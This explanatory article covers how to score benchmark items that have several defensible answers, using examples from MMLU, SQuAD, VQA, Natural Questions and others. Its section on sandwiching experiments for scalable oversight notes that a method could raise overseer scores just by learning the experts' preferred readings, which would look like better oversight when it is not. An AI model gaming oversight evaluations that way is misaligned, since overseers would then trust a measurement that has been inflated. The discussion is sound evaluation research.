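# Acceptable-answer sets: scoring ambiguous evaluation items that have more than one right answer

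## Ambiguous items and the ways to score them

Some test questions have more than one right answer because people can read them in more than one way. *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Google query: "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film had its world premiere in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British cinemas on 16 November. Someone who takes "come out" to mean the first showing will give the earlier date, while someone who takes it to mean the first day anyone could buy a ticket will give the later one. If the answer sheet lists only 4 November, the second person loses the point despite knowing the facts.

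A question can seem to have only one answer until somebody reads the relevant Wikipedia article and finds a second date that also fits. Min and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity as depending on both the question and the available evidence, and they found it in over half of the search queries they sampled. One remedy is to list every acceptable answer and give the point for any of them.

### One right answer or several

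An item is one question or judging task in an evaluation. Its key is the answer or answers a grader marks responses against. A reading is an interpretation of the item that fixes the right answer, and it is defensible if a competent, well-informed person could reasonably adopt it. The acceptable-answer set contains every answer that is right under at least one defensible reading. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls this the valid response set. For the film question, the set is {4 November 2001, 16 November 2001}, and 14 November is still wrong.

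For a test of n items, let y_i stand for the response to item i and A_i for that item's acceptable-answer set. Then

score = (1/n) Σ 1[y_i ∈ A_i]

where the sum runs over all n items and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it fails. This is any-match scoring: every member of the set earns the full point. Single-key scoring puts one answer, k_i, in place of the set and counts the items on which y_i = k_i. Provided that k_i belongs to A_i, the any-match score can never be the lower of the two, and the gap between them is the share of items on which the respondent gave an acceptable answer other than k_i. Take a test with the film question and nine items that have only one right answer each. Somebody who gets everything right but writes "16 November" scores 1.0 under any-match scoring and 0.9 under a key that holds only the premiere.

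Guerdan and colleagues call the any-match figure a model's "true performance", a name that fits only if all defensible readings are equally valid.

The formula also assumes one answer per response, but respondents sometimes hedge by giving both dates. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates for language models, handles this by instructing its grading model to accept any response whose answers all belong to the correct set, even if it omits some members. A response with one or both of the right dates passes, but one that adds a wrong date fails. Coverage scoring penalizes omissions by basing credit on how many of the acceptable answers a response supplies. Min and colleagues use a version of it.

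### Why a response can miss the key

When a grader marks a response wrong, the mark shows only that the response did not match the answer key. The respondent may have erred, the key may be wrong, or the response and the key may both be right under different readings of the item.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for telling faulty keys from unclear questions. They applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was then a standard test for language models. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each subject. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the published key. From the results, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error of some kind.

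The faults vary by subject. In virology, about a third of the sampled questions had a clearly wrong answer key, often on simple matters such as the description of a pandemic. The law questions assume American law without always saying so, so a respondent who reasons from another country's law can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Our World in Data and Transparency International give conflicting answers to a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties. These faults affected how the models of the time ranked. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first when the researchers removed the faulty questions.

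The right repair depends on the cause. A wrong answer in the key needs to be replaced. If the designer adds the right answer but keeps the wrong one, the test will give false credit, meaning points for answers that are wrong under every defensible reading or right only by accident. An item with two readings needs no replacement answer, since the one in the key is correct under one of them.

The pattern of scores can only partly reveal the cause without anyone reading the items, judging by *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). Land and Bikel collected responses from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, four of which test models that judge other models' work. Stronger models ordinarily match the key more often, so Land and Bikel looked for items where the reverse was true. For each item, they fit one curve on which an arbitrarily strong model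 would always match the key and another on which it never would, and they flagged the item if the second curve fit better. They then had GPT-5.4 pool the opinions of several strong models about each key. By that standard, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the others.

Strong models can disagree with an answer key because the key is wrong, because the item is ambiguous, or because the question is too hard even for them, so a person still has to check the item. Land and Bikel checked such items and found keys that rewarded following a formatting rule over giving a better answer, mistakes copied unchanged from older datasets, and items with no stable best answer, such as those with duplicate options or answers that depend on a convention. Items with no stable best answer were mostly toward the bottom of their ranked list of suspects, as one would expect,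 because nearly all good models choose the same other answer when the key is plainly wrong but split when the item is ambiguous.

A key can also be faulty because it is too narrow, even where answers look objective. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, uses automated tests as its key. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a 27.6% subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions.

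### Ambiguity and vagueness

An expression is ambiguous if it has several meanings, and vague if a meaning has no clear boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry uses the word "child" as an example of both. It can mean somebody's offspring, of any age, or a young person. If a couple's only daughter is forty, the number of children they have is one in the first sense and none in the second. Someone who asks them how many children they have can resolve the ambiguity by saying which sense they meant. But the second sense is also vague, and the questioner's intentions don't settle its boundary, because there is no particular day on which a person stops being young. "Anyone under eighteen" is a useful rule for some purposes, but it is not one of the word's meanings.

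This affects how precisely the designer can specify A_i. For an ambiguous item, the designer can list the meanings and answer the question under each, but a vague item has no clear point at which an answer stops being acceptable. For example, "Is a 180 cm man tall?" has two defensible answers, while the same question about a 210 cm man has one. Somewhere between those heights the set shrinks from {yes, no} to {yes}, and nobody can say exactly where, because "borderline case" is itself a vague term.

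Sources differ on whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are very similar. For example, "tall" could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm". Guerdan and colleagues keep the two terms separate but score both the same way, with one set that covers ambiguous and vague instructions.

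Strictly speaking, the film question may be underspecified rather than ambiguous or vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry separates ambiguity from underspecification. "I am going to visit my aunt" leaves open which side of the family the aunt is on, yet "aunt" has only one meaning. "Come out" is arguably similar, since it covers both premieres and general releases and the question doesn't specify which. Benchmark builders call all of this ambiguity, and the loose usage does little harm to scoring because two dates answer the question either way.

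### Delete, rewrite, ask or widen

A designer who finds an ambiguous item can delete it, rewrite it, let the respondent ask for clarification, or keep the wording and accept more answers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) removed the ambiguous examples from a collection of fact-checking benchmarks and put them in a separate dataset. For the film item, the designer could add "in cinemas" to the question or let the respondent ask which date the questioner wants.

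Each method has drawbacks. Deleting ambiguous items can remove what a test is meant to measure. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many people regard judgements about harmful or derogatory language as inherently subjective, so a safety evaluation without ambiguous items would hardly be possible. Rewriting an item depends on somebody having noticed the other reading, and it replaces the question a real person typed with a tidier one. Min and colleagues note that clarifying questions prolong the session for a user who wanted an answer. Widening the key requires somebody to decide which readings are defensible, and it also makes guessing easier. On a four-option item, the chance level (the score that random answering would earn) is 25% with one option in the key and 50% with two.

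### When the respondent is an overseer

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer, a person or model that judges another system's work. Researchers usually test overseers by using experts' verdicts as the answer key. The best-known design of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The name refers to the model's position between two groups of people. Non-experts, who understand the task and want to do it well but lack the knowledge, work with a model that has much of that knowledge but does not reliably use it for them. Experts give no help, not even in writing, and only evaluate the result at the end. If the non-experts can reach the experts' standard this way, the method has some chance of working on future systems that no expert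 can check.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using the published answer keys of two multiple-choice benchmarks in place of the experts. On MMLU, participants working alone got 57.2% of the questions right, the model got 65.6% under the best prompting method, and participants who could chat with the model got 75.4%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. The other benchmark asked about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, and the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 66.9%, 76.8% and 93.5%. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group.

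Later results have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for more elaborate forms of assistance over letting human judges consult a model, and the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model that had found such an advantage. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, applying it to people who want software but can't fully specify what they want.

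Ambiguity enters such experiments through the reference answers. Suppose that an overseer judges 100 items, that 10 of them have two defensible verdicts, and that the experts wrote down one verdict for each. An overseer who makes no mistakes but shares the experts' reading on only half of those ten scores 95, and the score doesn't distinguish the five mismatches from real mistakes. A training method that taught overseers only which reading the experts tend to prefer could raise the score to 100, which would be mistaken for an improvement in oversight. Bowman and colleagues list their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limitations of their study, and the error rate that Gema and colleagues later estimated for MMLU suggests that even those questions had some errors.

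Experts disagree much more often about open-ended work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, then tested whether models chose the same winners. They kept only verdicts that researchers had given with strong confidence, after a discussion, and only pairs with a clear gap in score. Even so, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the resulting key 77% of the time. The best model they tested agreed 60% of the time. The researchers disagreed partly about substance, such as whether a technique would work, and partly because someone had misread a proposal. A key that accepted every expert's verdict would therefore include some mistakes.

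## Several annotators' answers as the key

One way to find an item's other acceptable answers is to ask several people the same question and keep all their answers. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark from Stanford, made this standard practice in question answering. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answer to each in the text. For the development and test questions, at least two more workers then highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered the question. Each of those questions therefore has three or more answers in its key, often nearly identical.

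### Exact match and word overlap

Rajpurkar and colleagues mark a response in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is any-match scoring that requires identical wording. The other measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the response's words that also occur in the key's answer) with recall (the share of the answer's words that also occur in the response):

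F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For one question, the workers' answers included "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the short phrase is the response and the long one is the key, the response contains two of the key's four words, not counting "the". Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Exact match is 0. When the key has several answers, the grader computes F1 against each and keeps the highest, so if a third worker had also written "monsoon trough", the response would score 1 on both F1 and exact match.

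The grader compares a response with each answer separately and keeps the highest score, so partial matches with different answers don't add up. On the film question, the response "4 November 2001 and 16 November 2001" would get an F1 of 0.6 against either date, because the extra words lower precision.

Most of the variety in SQuAD's keys comes from annotators who agree on the answer but highlight different amounts of text. Real ambiguity is rarer. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 development questions and labelled 6.1% ambiguous, either because the question had no unique answer or because the researchers disagreed with the crowdworker. One is about "the main goal of criminal punishment", although the passage describes crime control only as "a major goal". Three annotators can easily miss a less common reading of such a question. If one person in ten reads it that way, all three will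 miss that reading 73% of the time (0.9³).

### Measuring people against the same key

To measure human performance on SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as a person's response and scored it against the remaining answers. This gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Models are scored against all the answers, so on a question with three answers, a model has three chances to match while a person has two.

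For example, suppose that half of all people would highlight a short phrase and half a longer one. A person matches at least one of two other annotators with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 75%. A model that chooses between the phrases by tossing a coin behaves just like another annotator, but it matches at least one of three with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%. It scores 12.5 points higher than a person with no difference in ability. For a model that behaves like another annotator, this advantage shrinks as people agree more. It is 1.6 points if nine in ten people would highlight the same phrase, and zero if everyone would.

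*MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions from meeting transcripts, corrects for this by leaving out one answer at a time. If a question has n answers, the grader scores the model against each subset of n − 1 answers and averages the results. In the coin-toss case, this brings the model's score back to 75%.

The human score depends heavily on which answers form the key and who is tested. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar dataset built on news articles, also tested people on 1,000 of SQuAD's development questions and compared their answers with a single group of crowd answers. These testers got 65.0% exact match and 80.7% F1, whereas the SQuAD paper reports 80.3% and 90.5% for people on the development set. Some of the difference may come from testing different people than Rajpurkar and colleagues did.

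SQuAD's crowdworkers were also at a disadvantage because their instructions recommended answering five questions every two minutes and nobody told them how well they were doing. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wanted a stronger baseline, so they took the test themselves. Each of them first answered 500 practice questions and checked the results against the key, then the group answered about 1,000 questions from the development set. They did as well as the best models of the time and clearly better than the crowdworkers. Practice presumably taught them how much detail SQuAD's answers usually include, which models learn from the training data. The models' apparent advantage in reading was therefore probably due in part to familiarity with the key's conventions.

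Always using the second answer also makes the human score depend on which annotator happened to come second. *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020), a French dataset modelled on SQuAD, avoids this by scoring each of a question's three answers in turn, with the other two as the key. The human score, averaged over the three runs, was 75.9% exact match and 91.2% F1 on the test set.

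Rotation doesn't remove the handicap, because models are still scored against all three answers. The smaller version of CamemBERT, a French language model, scored 78.4% exact match, 2.5 points above people, but its F1 of 88.4% was below theirs. The third answer could account for some or all of that lead in exact match. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues point out that every extra answer in a key makes a match more likely, and they give this as one reason why people score higher on SQuAD's exact match than on FQuAD's. Another reason is that French answers are longer, averaging 4.24 words compared with 2.72 for English ones, and exact match falls quickly as answers get longer.

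### Two human scores for SQuAD

Later papers on SQuAD give a different human baseline, 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues attribute it to the 2016 paper, but that paper reports 77.0% and 86.8%, and a footnote limits all its results to version 1.0 of the dataset. The higher scores are for version 1.1. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list 82.304 and 91.221 for that version's test set, and Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* was already giving the human score as 82.304 on 15 January 2018.

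Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, give the rounded figures in a table without explaining how they were obtained. They describe the SQuAD 1.1 baseline as a single person's performance and think it probably underestimates how well people do, so a switch to majority voting is unlikely to explain the rise. More likely, the test set's answers changed between versions. A new method of scoring people should have raised the human scores on both the development and test sets, but the development scores barely moved, from 80.3% and 90.5% in the 2016 paper to the 80.5% and 91% that d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues list for version 1.1.

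The Fortune story was about a model from Alibaba that scored 82.44 in exact match, 0.136 points above the human score. The test set has 9,533 questions, so the lead amounts to 13 questions. If people split nine to one between two answers on every question, the extra answer in the model's key would by itself add more than ten times that lead to its score. *Multi-granularity hierarchical attention fusion networks for reading comprehension and question answering* (2018), which describes the model, reports an F1 of 88.6%, still below the human F1. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking charity, called the comparison with human readers "less impressive than it seems". Models passed the human F1 that September, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

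By 2023 the best systems led people by 8.3 points in exact match. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) still saw reasons to distrust such leads, one being that the human score came from comparing one arbitrary annotator with two others.

For SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the paragraph can't answer, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang changed how they measured human performance. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer as the human response, which scored 86.9% on exact match and 89.5% on F1. Voting filters out one worker's slips, but the result is a small group's score, and few readers would guess that from a table row labelled "Human".

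### Letting votes set the credit

Exact match with any annotator is also vulnerable to errors in the key. If one careless worker gives a wrong answer, every response that repeats it is marked correct. Requiring several annotators to agree on an answer is a natural defence.

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, a large collection of questions about images, had ten people answer each question. They expected disagreement, both harmless ("white", "tan" and "off-white" for the same object) and real (some people answer "yes" and others "no"). If n of the ten gave the same answer as the model, the model earns

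accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

so one supporter is worth a third of a point, two are worth two thirds, and three or more earn the full point. The formula is still in use, for example in *StaR-KVQA* (2025). It requires many answers to every question, and *Visual question answering*, a survey from 2025, lists the time and expense of collecting them as its main practical limitation.

A footnote in the VQA paper slightly changes how scores are calculated. A person's answer can be compared only with the nine others, so Agrawal and colleagues score models against each of the ten possible groups of nine annotators and average the results. MeeQA uses the same correction, which VQA had a year before SQuAD appeared. With this averaging, an answer needs four supporters for full credit. An answer with three gets 0.9, because the three groups that leave out a supporter give it 2/3 and the other seven give it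 1.

*Ask Your Neurons* (2016), another study of questions about images, proposes two further rules and recommends reporting both. The first averages a response's match with each annotator's answer. For one-word answers scored as match or no match, this average is the share of the panel that gave the same answer. The second takes the best match with any annotator's answer, as SQuAD does. The table applies the different rules to a panel of ten annotators.

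| Annotators who gave the answer | Match with any annotator | VQA, averaged over groups of nine | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

VQA's rule gives little credit to an answer from a single annotator but full credit once a few agree. If six annotators say "yes" and four say "no", both answers get the full point. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, object that this can reward a model that doesn't use the picture. They argue that answering "yes" to every yes/no question should score about 50%, but under VQA's rule it scores 71%. Part of that comes from an imbalance in the data, since 58.83% of the answers to such questions are "yes". Most of the remaining 12 points or so must come from questions on which annotators split and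 a minority "yes" still received credit. Whether that credit is deserved depends on the question. "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", one of VQA's own examples, may have two defensible answers when annotators have only a photograph. A question about whether there is a dog in the picture usually has one, and "no" is still wrong if four annotators missed the dog.

The rule can be too harsh on open questions. If ten people give ten different answers, no response can score more than 0.3. People give an average of 2.7 distinct answers per question for real photographs, and their own accuracy is 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. Some of that disagreement is only in wording. "Happy" and "joyful" count as different answers, for example, unless the key includes lists of synonyms and aliases.

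Natural Questions, which Google researchers released in 2019, uses annotators' votes to decide whether a question has an answer. Each item pairs a real search query with a Wikipedia page that may not contain the answer. Five people annotate every development and test question. If at least two of them find an answer on the page, the model must give an answer that matches one of theirs. Otherwise, the correct response is that the page has no answer.

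This scoring rule combines a strict requirement with a lenient one. An answer that only one annotator gave counts in full if somebody else found a different answer, but doesn't count if the other four found none. Requiring two annotators to find an answer protects the key against one person's mistake, but it also discards what one attentive person noticed. Suppose a page answers the query only under an unusual reading, which one person in ten would think of. Five annotators will include fewer than two such people 92% of the time, and a model that finds the answer will then lose the point. For a study of how much answers vary, 25 people also annotated each of 302 questions. A panel of that size would include at least one person who thinks of the unusual reading 93% of the time, but it is far too expensive for a whole test set.

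### A panel of prize-winning papers

Crowdworkers can answer simple questions, such as what colour a wall is, but harder questions need a more skilled panel. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws its panel from the winners of two student competitions, the Chinese CUMCM and the international MCM. Contestants get a loosely specified practical problem and a few days to build a mathematical model of it. They choose their own assumptions, so good teams can reach different results. The benchmark has 18 such problems from 2023 to 2025, and AI agents have to report the numbers that answer the final question.

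Wu and colleagues collected every available paper that had won the top award. The benchmark also has a reference result from one prize-winning paper for each problem, but they thought that using it alone as the key would treat one team's choices as the truth. Of the 99 papers they collected, 94 report the quantities that the benchmark scores. For each problem, the grader measures how close the agent's numbers are to each paper's on a scale from 0 to 1, then averages the scores, giving each paper equal weight. For yes-or-no answers, the average is the share of papers that agree with the agent.

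One problem concerns momentum in tennis. Ten of the eleven winning papers conclude that the data support it, and the eleventh, the benchmark's original reference, concludes that they do not. An agent that agrees with the majority scores 10/11 (0.909), and one that agrees with the original reference scores 1/11 (0.091). If the original reference were the only key, the majority's conclusion would be marked wrong. Under any-match scoring, either conclusion would receive the full point.

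The 0.091 comes entirely from the reference paper's agreement with itself. If the grader removed that paper's answer from the key before scoring it, as SQuAD does when scoring human annotators, the paper would get 0. Yet the paper earned the same award as the others, and Wu and colleagues attribute the split to a choice between valid statistical tests. They therefore exclude such divided problems from their headline rankings.

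Share-of-panel credit also lowers the highest possible score. No answer to the tennis question earns more than 0.909, and where the winning papers report widely different numbers, no answer can be close to all of them. The best agent in the study, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 64.58% across the benchmark. Some of the 35 points it missed were unattainable for any agent because the prize-winners disagreed.

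All these votes measure how common an answer is among the annotators. That is good evidence of correctness when annotators make mistakes independently, because their wrong answers then tend to differ. It is much weaker evidence when many of them make the same mistake or few of them think of a correct reading. If nine of ten annotators gave the film's general-release date and one gave the premiere date, VQA's rule would give the premiere date 0.3. A wrong date that one annotator had misremembered would get the same score, so someone would have to look up the film to tell the two apart.

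Experts' answers need the same kind of check. Another problem in Wu and colleagues' benchmark concerns the speed of a Chinese dragon dance, in which a long line of performers winds through a spiral. The agents they compared converged on a value that differed from the prize-winning reference. An audit against the problem's physical constraints showed that the reference value was impossible and the agents were right, so Wu and colleagues corrected the key.

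## Another wording or another reading

A second entry can belong in a key because it rewords the first or because it answers another reading of the question. One item in Natural Questions asks who the chief executive of Apple is, and its key lists "Timothy Donald Cook". "Tim Cook" is the same answer in another wording. On the film question, the key lists "4 November", and someone who writes "16 November" has read the question as asking about the general release.

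Adding "Tim Cook" to the key corrects the matching rule. The question stays the same, and people who knew the answer no longer lose points for their wording. Adding "16 November" changes the question itself, which was about the premiere and can now be answered with the date of either of two events. Unlike adding "Tim Cook", this can reward a mistake, because someone who took the question to be about the premiere and wrongly believed it happened on 16 November now gets the point.

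A complete acceptable-answer set needs both kinds of entry. If W(a) stands for all the wordings of an answer a, and an item has two readings whose answers are a₁ and a₂, then

A = W(a₁) ∪ W(a₂)

A new alias makes one of the W sets larger, while a new reading adds another W set.

### Aliases from a database

Annotators rarely list every name for a thing. One may highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but nobody asks them to add "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov". In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) took the missing names from Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. Freebase lists five other names that Sun Life Stadium has had, for example, and they added all five to the answer key. For TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, they used aliases its creators had collected from Wikipedia. Si and colleagues then scored the same model's answers with the old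 and new keys.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entries per key, before and after | 1.00 → 14.03 | 1.74 → 13.04 | 1.00 → 5.60 |
| Exact match, before and after | 49.9% → 54.7% | 34.9% → 36.4% | 18.9% → 19.6% |
| Newly accepted answers that were correct, out of 50 checked | 50 | 48 | 47 |

(The SQuAD scores are low because the model had to find the right passage in Wikipedia for itself.)

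TriviaQA gained the most, 4.8 points, probably because 93% of its answers are names of things that a database can list. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Freebase raised the score by about 2.4 points, half as much as those from Wikipedia.

A higher score doesn't show that the new keys are better, because a key listing every possible string would give perfect accuracy, as Si and colleagues point out. So they checked fifty answers per dataset that the old keys had marked wrong and the new keys marked right. They judged all but five correct. Of those five, two were wrong, two were debatable and one belonged to a faulty question.

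The check covers only the aliases that this one model produced, though. Most of the dozen or so new entries per key went unused. A second check found that some entries were bad, and a different model might use those. The researchers had also used the expanded keys to find more training passages, counting a passage as useful if it contained any name in the key. In a sample of fifty such passages for SQuAD, 16 were wrong.

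Ten of those 16 failed because the question asked for one particular name. The answer to "What is Everton football club's semi-official club nickname?" is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, which refers to the same club but doesn't answer the question. Likewise, "Tim Cook" would not answer "What is Tim Cook's full name?" Si and colleagues suspect that SQuAD has many such questions because its writers worked from Wikipedia paragraphs, which often open with a list of the subject's names. Two names can therefore be interchangeable for one item but not for another, and a database of aliases has no information about the item.

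The other failures were simpler. The database listed "France" as an alias of "Paris", which is a mistake. It also listed "III" as an alias of "3", which is generally right but led to a passage about the APG III system.

Aliases also do much worse on answers that people find hard to judge. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) collected 371 responses from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, including many on which the judges had reversed their first ruling. The final rulings counted 254 responses (about 68%) as correct. Exact match rejected all 371. With Wikipedia aliases added, it accepted seven, and the change in its agreement with the judges implies that five were right and two were wrong. Seven is far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that a list of names helps little when the dispute is about something else. For instance, the judges eventually accepted "endoscope"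 where the answer was "laparoscope".

### How many missed answers are wordings

Once models began to answer in full sentences, exact match rejected many correct answers besides aliases. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured how many, using 301 items from Natural Questions and answers from 12 models, which gave 1,490 different question–answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair with the help of a search engine, without knowing which model had written the answer or whether it was in the key. A third person settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed.

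InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human marking, which moved it from last of the twelve by a wide margin to level with the fourth-best. When the same model was first shown 64 example questions with short answers, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human marking, the best of all. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human-marked accuracy by only about four, so they had mostly taught it how long an answer should be. The previous leader, EMDR², went from 53.2% to 73.1%. Human judges at the EfficientQA competition in 2020 had already rated nearly a third of mismatched answers as definitely or possibly correct.

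The human judges accepted 493 pairs that exact match had rejected, and Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause.

| Why exact match missed the answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" | 50.3% |
| The question has many answers and the key lists only some | The US Postal Service, as an example of a government monopoly | 20.6% |
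| More or less detail than the key | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | 15.0% |
| Ambiguous question, or a wrong key | Two dates for the "next" episode of the series *iZombie*, depending on when somebody asks | 14% |

So at least half of the recovered answers were different wordings of the keyed answer. Different readings of the question account for at most 14%. The true share is lower, because the 14% includes items whose key was wrong, such as one that gave the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group. If every difference in detail counts as a different reading, the upper limit rises to 29%.

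The questions with many answers fit neither description. "What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" has only one sensible reading but several right answers. The answer key needs more entries, but adding them doesn't change the question's meaning.

Alternative readings were rarer than alternative wordings but harder to agree on. Most of the 202 disagreements between the two judges came from ambiguous questions, questions with many answers, and questions whose answer changes over time. People seldom disagree about alternative wordings, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

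Model judges of the time had the same weakness to a greater degree. Kamalloo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the key and the response, and asked whether the response was correct. GPT-4 still rejected 137 of the 493 answers. It fixed most of the failures caused by wording or detail, but did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong keys. Mainly comparing a response with the key can identify two phrases with the same meaning, but it won't reveal a reading that the key's author never thought of.

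### What strict keys still cost in 2026

Many benchmarks still score answers by comparing strings. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) audits six that test short answers to questions about images. In one case a model, given a photograph of a jet, named the airline as "Air France", and the benchmark marked this wrong because its key was "Airfrance". The researchers collected 37,033 answers marked wrong from six models and had a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, judge whether each meant the same as the key. When people reviewed 570 of its decisions, they agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances.

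The judge accepted 31.5% of the answers marked as errors, and a second judge model accepted 33.7%. The share depended heavily on what the questions asked for. On ST-VQA, where models mostly read text in photographs, up to 48% of a model's errors were acceptable answers. On the machine-written questions of ChartQA, which usually ask for a number, at most about 4% were acceptable for the four models that took the whole test. There are few ways to word a number, but a question about the text on a stop sign can be answered with "Stop", "Stop sign" or "It reads STOP".

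Nearly all of these are alternative wordings. The judge was given only the question, the key and the response, not the image, so it could not check an answer based on another reading of the picture. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how many readings the six keys omit.

Rankings changed much less than in 2023. Among those four models, only two pairs of neighbours swapped places, one on each of two benchmarks. Ye and colleagues had told every model to answer with a single word or phrase, which probably explains most of the difference, since no model lost points for writing sentences as InstructGPT had. The gaps between models still changed. On ST-VQA, Gemma 3 led Llama 3.2 by 1.4 points under the official key and by 3.7 after the audit.

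Simple rules can repair only a small part of this. A program that accepted more forms of the answer keys and stripped phrases such as "The answer is" from responses recovered about 17% of the acceptable answers that the judge had found, mostly by accepting more forms of the keys. For answers with no entry in an alias database, *Return of EM* (2024) similarly adds forms typical of each kind of answer, so that "thirteen" can match "13", but paraphrases are harder to list in advance.

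A strict key can also make a formatting difference look like an inability to apply a rule. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asks models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, first without help and then with the text of the rule. A model that fails both times apparently can't apply a rule it has just read. In an early version, this happened in 168 of 3,042 cases. Epstein, a general practitioner, read most of them and found that many answers were right. Models had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or had used a slightly longer dash in "2-6".

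Epstein gave nine of the items a fixed list of options and ran every model on them again. Failures of this kind on those nine fell from 107 to 16, and every model's overall score on the unaided questions rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of that improvement may only reflect that recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one. If capitals, underscores and dashes had been ignored when scoring, 25 of the 107 would have been marked correct. Most of the rest were paraphrases.

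Another item in the same benchmark also marked correct answers wrong, but because its key was out of date. The question was how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key's answer, taken from a 2017 review, was at least ten years, but the Australian guideline changed the minimum to five years in 2020. Nineteen of 28 models gave the current rule and lost the point, while eight gave the old one and received it. Because the benchmark covers current rules, "five years" is the only correct answer, not another wording of "ten years" or the answer to another reading of the question. Epstein therefore replaced the old answer instead of adding a second one.

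### Years, cities and singers

Some pairs of answers are harder to classify. For example, the key for a question about when a shop opened might have "October 1982", and the response might be "1982". Both are true, but they aren't two wordings of one answer, because "1982" would also be true of a shop that opened in March 1982. The year is enough if the question is worded "in what year", but if it is worded only "when", a competent person could take it either way. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both the year and the full date for when the American flag gained its fiftieth star.

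Li and colleagues adapted rules from quiz contests for such cases. If a question asks what year the Second World War ended and the key gives the full date, they accept "1945". They also accept "August 3, 2009" when the key says "2009". This second rule needs some care, because a grader with only "1982" in the key can't tell whether "October 1982" is right. "March 1982" would match just as well, so somebody has to look up the month.

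A vague answer can also fit more than one reading. "November 2001" is true of both the premiere and the general release of the Harry Potter film. If the grader accepts it, the respondent gets the point without choosing between the two events, and may not know either date.

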